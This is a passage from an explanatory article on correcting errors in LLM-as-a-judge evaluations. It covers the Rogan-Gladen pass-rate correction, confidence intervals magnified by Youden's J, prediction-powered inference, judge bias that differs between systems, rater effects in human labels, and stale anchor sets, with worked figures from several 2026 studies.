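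Sunkavalli blames the larger error on overfitting, but there is a simpler explanation. The audit's figures imply that the human scores had a standard deviation $\sigma$ of about 180 points, and the judges' average correlation $r$ with them was 0.515. The formula given earlier for stretched survey answers then predicts the error of the best straight line and that of a correction that restores the full human spread:

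$$\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2} \approx 154 \qquad\qquad \sigma\sqrt{2(1-r)} \approx 177$$

Both predictions match the observed errors to within about a point. Percentile mapping would therefore do worse on individual essays even with unlimited anchors, though it suits a developer who only needs to know how many essays deserve each score. The calculation also shows that no straight-line correction could bring the error much below 154 at this correlation.

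The remaining error is mostly disagreement about particular essays, and some of that disagreement comes from errors in the human scores. Repeated scoring doesn't remove it either. By the usual standard of 0.80, nine judges gave consistent enough scores in one attempt, and the other three needed two. Even the best judge, averaged over three attempts, was less accurate than a second trained rater on three of the four English essay sets.

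Adding anchors helps mainly when the correction is more flexible than a line. Morandi estimates that a line stops improving after 30 to 50 anchors. With 100 anchors in his experiment, a flexible curve fitted by a neural network was no better than a line, but with 1,500 its average error was smaller (0.32 against 0.36 on a five-point scale). The judge was simulated with a bend built into its scores, and the reference scores came from GPT-4, so the experiment shows that a flexible method can find a bend but doesn't show that real judges have one.

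### Correcting a pass rate

For pass/fail judgments, a developer often needs only the share of answers that are correct. Two error rates are then enough. Sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of correct answers that the judge passes, and specificity, $q_0$, is the share of incorrect answers that it fails. If the true share of correct answers is $\theta$, the judge's pass rate $p$ is

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

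The first term counts the correct answers that pass and the second the incorrect answers that slip through. Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for disease screening in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passes 66% of answers, the share that should pass is (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.36 / 0.6, or 60%.

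The same judge would pass 54% of a weak system's answers if 40% were correct, and 84% of a strong system's answers if 90% were correct. The raw pass rates overstate the weak system's accuracy and understate the strong one's, shrinking the difference between them from 50 percentage points to 30. The true difference is multiplied by the denominator, known as Youden's $J$, which is 0.6 here.

The method extends to rating scales by using a table of how often the judge gives each score to answers that deserve each score. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a central tendency rating 1,000 conference papers on six levels. The judge gave "weak accept" to 312 papers when 250 deserved it, and the correction brought the estimate to 265. The correction improves the totals but doesn't identify which papers received the wrong score. It also needs enough anchors at every level, including the rare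 levels.

### Why weak judges are hard to correct

A developer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from the anchors, and dividing by $J$ magnifies any error in those estimates. With $n$ test answers, $m_1$ correct anchors and $m_0$ incorrect ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

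The table applies this to three judges, with a true rate of 60%, 1,000 test answers and 100 anchors of each kind.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | $J$ | Raw pass rate | Typical 95% interval after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 59% | 55% to 65% |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.6 | 66% | 50% to 70% |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.3 | 58% | 36% to 84% |

The weakest judge's raw pass rate is close to the true rate only because its two kinds of error happen to cancel. They wouldn't cancel on a system with a different true rate.

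A developer who ignored the judge and had people label 200 randomly chosen test answers would get an interval of about 53% to 67%, which is narrower than the corrected interval for the judge with a $J$ of 0.6. Lee and colleagues calculate that, if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 before the corrected judge can do better than people labelling the same number of answers. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers, was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. Even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

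Prediction-powered inference avoids the magnification by starting from the human pass rate on the anchors and adjusting it according to how the judge's pass rate differs between the anchors and the test answers. If the judge is poor, the adjustment gets little weight and the estimate relies mostly on the human labels. But the method normally needs new anchors for every system.

### When the judge errs more on one system

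It is cheaper to measure a judge's error rates on one system and reuse them for another. When both systems share the same correction, $q_0$ cancels out of the comparison:

$$\theta_A - \theta_B = \frac{p_A - p_B}{J}$$

The shared correction only enlarges the raw difference. If the raw difference has the wrong sign, the corrected one does too and is further from the truth.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a case. Mistral Large judged whether the reasoning of two models supported the correct answer to biology questions. It passed 99% of Qwen 2.5 7B's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3 12B's. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's.

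| Estimate | Gemma minus Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with Qwen's error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using separate error rates avoided the confidently wrong conclusion, but the resulting interval was too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference identified the correct winner but overestimated its lead.

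Fiedler recommends comparing $J$ between systems before sharing a correction. Here, that check would have clearly shown a difference, with $J$ at 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. But the check can miss problems. On mathematics questions, the difference in $J$ was not statistically significant, yet the shared correction turned a near tie into an 8.9-point lead for Qwen.

Correcting each system separately can also make a ranking less accurate. Lee and colleagues ranked six chatbots by win rate, using human votes as the reference for the right ranking. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, separate corrections raised the share of trials with exactly the right ranking from 0% to 37%. With GPT-4.1, the corrections lowered it from 86% to 46%, because noise in the estimated error rates outweighed the judge's bias. When the researchers set aside 40% of the labelled comparisons for calibration instead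 of 10%, the corrections improved GPT-4.1's rankings too.

A judge's errors can also differ between two prompts to the same system. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about invented films, cities and scientists, and tested whether follow-up messages led them to make up facts. The automatic scorer looked good overall, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.916, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% between prompts. The samples were too small to establish that these rates really differed.

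On 300 matched cases, the scorer found 9.3 percentage points more made-up claims after a message expressing confidence in the model's knowledge than after a neutral one. The reference rater found a difference of 2.3 points, which could be due to chance. That rater was another language model, so the experiment shows that two automatic methods disagree but doesn't measure how far either is from human judgment. When Crayton corrected a different comparison using separate error rates for each prompt, the result was too uncertain to use.

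### Errors in the human scores

All these methods treat the human scores as correct. If one strict rater scores the whole anchor set half a point too low, an offset will make the judge half a point too strict as well.

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) examines 6,312 ratings of news summaries that OpenAI had collected from 15 trained raters. Two raters of the same summary often disagreed. Their agreement ranged from 0.31 to 0.50 depending on the criterion, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, though these figures are low partly because most scores were near the top of the rating scale. Three raters were consistently lenient, three tended to be severe, and one of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale.

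T5 had the highest raw average among the systems that wrote summaries, but two models that OpenAI had trained on human feedback overtook it when Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish adjusted for these habits with the many-facet Rasch model. The researchers present this as a proof of concept. They fitted the Rasch model separately for each system, so the new ranking depends on the separate scales having the same zero point, which the analysis doesn't establish.

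Random mistakes in human labels can also bias the correction. If people mislabel 10% of correct and 10% of incorrect answers, a system that is right 90% of the time will appear to be right 82% of the time. A correction based on those labels will move the estimate toward 82%, even if the judge is perfect. *Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* (2025) describes the same problem in research that uses models to label data, where matching the human labels more closely brings the result closer to a distorted benchmark.

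A developer can limit both problems by having several people score overlapping parts of the anchor set. The overlap lets the developer estimate each rater's severity before calibrating the judge, and disagreements show how noisy the labels are.

### When an anchor set goes out of date

An anchor set can go out of date because the material changes, even if the judge stays the same. Suppose 60% of the anchor answers are correct and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Then 82% of the answers it passes are correct. For a weaker system that gets only 30% right, that figure falls to 56%. A correction that predicts the human score from the judge's score, as a fitted line or curve does, would therefore be too generous to the weaker system.

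The sensitivity and specificity correction still works when the pass rate changes, as long as the judge passes correct and incorrect answers at the same rates as before. Those rates can change if, for example, the new answers are longer or in a different style. Detecting such a change requires new human scores.

A change in the judge is easier to detect, because the developer only has to compare the judge's old and new scores for a fixed set of essays. In Sunkavalli's simulations, 20 essays were enough to detect each of the four larger version changes at least 86% of the time. The 19-point change between the two versions of Opus took about 100 essays. The developer should store the old scores, because the old version may no longer be available when the new one arrives. Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 during the audit, after it had scored the Portuguese essays but before it could score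 the English ones.
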